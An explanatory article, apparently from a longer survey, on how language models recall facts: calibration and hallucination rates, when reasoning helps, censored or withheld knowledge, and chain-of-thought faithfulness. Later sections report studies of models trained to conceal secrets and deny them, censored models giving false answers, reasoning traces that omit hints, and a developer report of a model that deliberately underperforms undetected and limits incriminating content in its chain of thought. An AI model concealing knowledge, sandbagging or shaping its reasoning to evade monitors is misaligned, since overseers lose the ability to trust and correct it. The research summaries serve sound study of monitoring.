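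In one simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds those in which it has low confidence. If its confidence has a ROC-AUC of 71, reducing the error rate to 5% would require withholding 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 right answers in every 1,000. With a ROC-AUC of 85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when ROC-AUC reaches about 95. The exact figures depend on how the simulation spreads confidence across answers, but the loss is large for any confidence signal in the usual range.

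Yona and colleagues propose that models express their confidence in each answer. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might give a different one. A user could then treat uncertain answers as leads to look up. This would flag guesses but not self-consistent errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer would be correct to express confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

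Voting is one way to do this today. Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over 15 samples. Accuracy hardly rose for most of the five models they tried, but wrong answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. When voting removed one of GPT-5 mini's errors on SimpleQA, it replaced the error with a refusal 74% of the time and with the right answer 26% of the time. Voting is therefore more useful for deciding when to decline than for finding the answer.

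### How current models score

SimpleQA set the pattern for recent closed-book tests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it with 4,326 questions, and GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a corrected subset because some reference answers were wrong and the questions covered topics unevenly. Yona and colleagues charted results on that subset and found that most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models that made few errors had declined many questions, and none combined few errors with a high share of correct answers.

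AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, tests newer models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals. The best net score at launch was only 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus, so even this model gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

Accuracy is now much higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66% in one of its settings in the latest table from Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5 led an earlier copy with 65%. Both models still did not answer about a third of the questions correctly.

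What models do with the remaining questions varies enormously. The test's hallucination rate is the share of these questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the latest table, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Among slightly older models, the newsletter karozieminski gives 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86% for GPT-5.5.

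Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 86%, so it gets about 34% of all questions wrong and declines 6%. The second has a rate of 36%, so it gets about 14% wrong and declines 26%. The first therefore makes more than twice as many false statements, despite having the same accuracy. A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know much, however. The lowest rate in the earlier table, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably declined almost everything it couldn't answer.

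Anthropic's own tests had similar results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of a 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly without search, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

Yona and colleagues cite several reports from 2024 and 2025 that reasoning raised hallucination rates and made models less likely to decline to answer. The reports' findings about particular models are now out of date. The 4% and 86% in recent tables suggest that how a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty matters at least as much as whether it reasons.

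### Deciding when to reason

Calderon and colleagues estimate that the strongest models can reach 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning. In their profiles, the share is about 15% for Gemini-3-Pro and 22% for GPT-5. Reasoning about every fact would be wasteful, because these models can state most facts directly. To reason only when necessary, a model has to detect that it is about to fail. Calderon and colleagues see this as a problem of metacognition, a model's awareness of its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues make the same argument about search, where a model that can't identify which facts it has stored will look up some of them unnecessarily and fail to look up some that it lacks.

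Suppose that out of 1,000 facts, a model can state 700 directly, 150 only with reasoning, and 150 not at all. A confidence signal flags 80% of the 300 facts that the model can't state directly and 20% of the other 700. If the model reasons only about the flagged facts, it reasons about 380, 62% fewer than the full 1,000. It recovers 120 of the 150 facts that need reasoning and misses the other 30.

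The model's quick answers on those 30 facts would tend to be wrong but confident. These are the worst errors to miss when checking a claim, because nothing about the answer prompts anyone to look again. Leaving reasoning on throughout is therefore safer for a short list of claims. At GPT-5's low setting, a trace on SimpleQA averaged fewer than 500 tokens. The choice is harder for a long draft with dozens of facts, because the model would have to stop and reason about each one as it writes. Calderon and colleagues suggest that better direct recall could avoid this problem until models become better at judging when to reason.

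A developer can test how well a model chooses when to reason by asking it the same questions with reasoning on and off and recording its confidence in the direct answers. If that confidence is no lower for facts the model recalls only with reasoning than for other facts, the model can't use it to decide when to reason.

### Signs and tests

| Condition | What a user may see | Test |
|---|---|---|
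| The model never stored the fact | Answers vary between samples, and the reasoning would fit other answers equally well | Give it source passages up to the answer, with reasoning off, for a sample of similar facts |
| The model stored the fact but can't recall it | It is right in one form of the question and wrong in another, or picks the answer from a list but can't name it | Add direct, reverse and shuffled multiple-choice questions, with reasoning on |
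| The model repeats a stable error | Every sample agrees and sounds confident | Ask a model from another family, or consult a document |
| Agreement depends on the position of an option | The model keeps choosing the same letter | Shuffle the options |
| Longer reasoning only makes the model answer more often | Fewer refusals and more wrong answers, with about as many right ones | Count right, wrong and declined answers at two settings |
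| A token limit cuts the reasoning short | The trace stops partway through, often followed by a refusal | Raise the limit and repeat the question |
| The model doesn't reason when it needs to | A quick, confident answer changes when reasoning is on | Compare both modes, and check whether confidence was lower where reasoning helped |

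## Withheld knowledge and what the written reasoning shows

A model may also fail to state a fact because its developers trained it not to. Reasoning can make a partly recalled fact more probable as an answer, but it doesn't obviously help when developers have trained the model to avoid that answer. Even when a model hasn't been trained to withhold its verdict on a claim, its written reasoning may not show what led to that verdict.

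### Models with known secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. Because the researchers chose the secrets, they could measure how well different methods uncovered them. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what it means. A third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but, if asked, says it has no information about the user's gender. All three did well on tasks that required the secret, so they had learned it.

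A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. It succeeded most often when the researchers prompted the secret-keeping model to continue a text instead of answering a question. With these prompts, the auditor guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Methods that read the network's activations, such as the logit lens, also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which then leaves little trace in the activations. When the model was asked directly for the secret word, no method revealed much.

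In an earlier version of the study, reading the model's activations had seemed far more effective. The researchers found that training on a few narrow examples had biased the activations toward the secret, and they corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Developers' training is longer and more varied, so the facts it teaches a model to withhold may be harder to find. None of the methods had the model reason before answering, so the study doesn't show whether a chain of thought would have revealed the secrets.

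### Censored topics

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compared the answers two Qwen3 models gave with reasoning on and off. Their Chinese developer trained the models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse questions about these topics or answer falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have stored some of the facts. The test has 90 questions and over 1,500 true facts. The researchers took these facts from an uncensored model's answers and verified them with another model.

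Turning reasoning on did not significantly change how honest the answers were. The comparison is only clear for Qwen3-32B, because the other model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, writes a reasoning trace even when reasoning is turned off. But three larger models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B) reasoned before answering, and all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty.

Further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects worked much better. It raised the share of facts that the smaller Qwen3 model revealed over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The new training text didn't cover the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights. No method removed all the false answers.

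The models could also judge statements that they would not correct unprompted. When the researchers presented a model's own answer as another model's, it identified false answers nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. This test left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false, so it was easier than checking real claims. But when the researchers asked the smaller model whether its own last reply contained inaccuracies, it said yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. A user who suspects that a model is withholding something may therefore get a more accurate answer by presenting the claim as someone else's and asking the model to judge it.

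### Why reasoning may not undo the training

A model's chance of stating a fact depends on which traces it writes and how it answers after each one. Suppose the correct answer to a question is a club called the Boardwalk. If half of the model's traces name the club, and the model gives that answer after 90% of those traces and never after the others, it answers correctly 45% of the time. Training could reduce this to 4.5% by making only 5% of traces name the club, or by leaving the traces unchanged and making the model give the answer after only 9% of those that name it.

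When a model fails to recall a fact, reasoning helps because extra computation or related facts make the right answer more probable. A model that withholds a fact can already reach the answer. The same weights produce its written reasoning and its final reply, so training can suppress the fact in either.

*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 skipped reasoning on at least 60% of sensitive prompts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a 70B version that ended its reasoning almost immediately and sometimes then gave a long answer that followed the official Chinese position.

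In other cases, the model wrote a trace but left parts of it out of the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's replies on 99 heavily censored topics. The traces nearly always contained more words related to the prompt than the answers did, so reading the trace may reveal something the answer omits. But traces often restate the question, which also adds these words, so the count doesn't show how many withheld facts the traces contained.

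Censorship depends on the topic, whereas recall failures are most common for obscure facts. If a model fails on well-documented facts about one sensitive topic but recalls obscure facts about other topics, it may be withholding information. In that case, consulting a document or a model from a developer with different policies is a better check than asking the model to reason more.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

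Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, the cues changed models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result contradicts the simple picture in which a question leads to reasoning that alone determines the answer.

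Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete.

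Someone checking a claim can easily hint at an answer by accident. A user might ask whether Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda and add that a music professor says so. The model could agree because the professor said so, but mention only the band's Manchester origins and the club's fame in its written reasoning.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found that the share of traces mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't apply to all reasoning models. The rates also depend on how researchers define a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

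A user who sees only the final answer learns even less about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. Some of it may reflect length, since an answer is usually much shorter than a trace and omits most of its content.

Researchers planted the hints in these experiments, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one club opened before another, then say yes again when asked the reverse, with a different justification each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

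### Right answers that the text did not produce

Gemini-2.5-Flash answered more questions correctly when its trace only repeated "Let me think.", so a model can reach a correct answer after writing text whose content didn't help. When a trace contains plausible facts, a reader can't tell from the trace alone whether the facts helped or only the extra computation did.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes this as one of three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

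| What happens | How researchers can test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation, but the text doesn't reflect what it computes | Change or remove parts of the trace, and check whether accuracy falls |
| The wording carries hidden information | Reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether accuracy falls |

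Traces are more informative when a task requires several written steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models math problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 attempts with these clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

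This is less reassuring for questions about single facts, which don't require written steps. METR points out that if a model can use a clue without writing anything, there is no strong reason to expect the clue to appear in the trace. The same is true of a fact the model can recall in a single pass.

METR also built an automatic detector that read the traces. It identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It worked well even on easy clues that the traces often didn't acknowledge. One likely reason is that a model copying the answer to a hard problem has no real solution to write down. A factual answer doesn't need a derivation, so a trace without one wouldn't reveal that the model had used a clue.

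### Explanations that help predict answers

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's judgment of a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it.

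Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

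About 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men rather than swerve toward four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve toward the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations of this kind, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations each time. That criticism applies here, since Mayne and colleagues collected only one output for each question. Some answers may have changed by chance, which would make some explanations look more misleading than they were. The study shows that explanations reveal something about how models weigh information. It doesn't show whether they reveal how a model recalled a fact, because the questions supplied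 all the details about each case.

### Traces from the newest models

Developers report that traces from some of their newest models are harder to use for oversight. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, but says auditors also need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

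Other developers' reports are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. The developers ran most of these tests themselves, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. No developer has published results for a full set of tests covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

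Most of this evidence concerns harmful behavior, so little of it bears directly on factual verdicts. However, Davies and Bearman also note that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. If those tasks include factual recall, the written reasoning will probably show even less about where an answer came from.

### Checking the statements in a trace

A trace can still help someone check a verdict, because its factual statements are true or false whether or not they caused the verdict. Suppose a model rejects the claim about the Haçienda, and its trace contains three statements: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a club there, and the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The first two could be true even if the verdict were wrong, but the third, if true, would show that the verdict is right, so it is the one to look up.

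Without a document to check against, the user can test a fact stated in the trace by factored checking, though the model may repeat its error. If the trace contains no relevant facts, as in the one about Mary Engle Pennington, the user can check only the answer.

A false statement in a trace is a useful warning even if it didn't make the answer wrong. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, wrong answers were more common after traces with a false fact, apparently mostly because the questions were harder. A user checking an unfamiliar claim usually doesn't know how hard it is for the model. A false statement in the trace suggests that the model has trouble with the subject, which is a good reason to check the verdict against another source.
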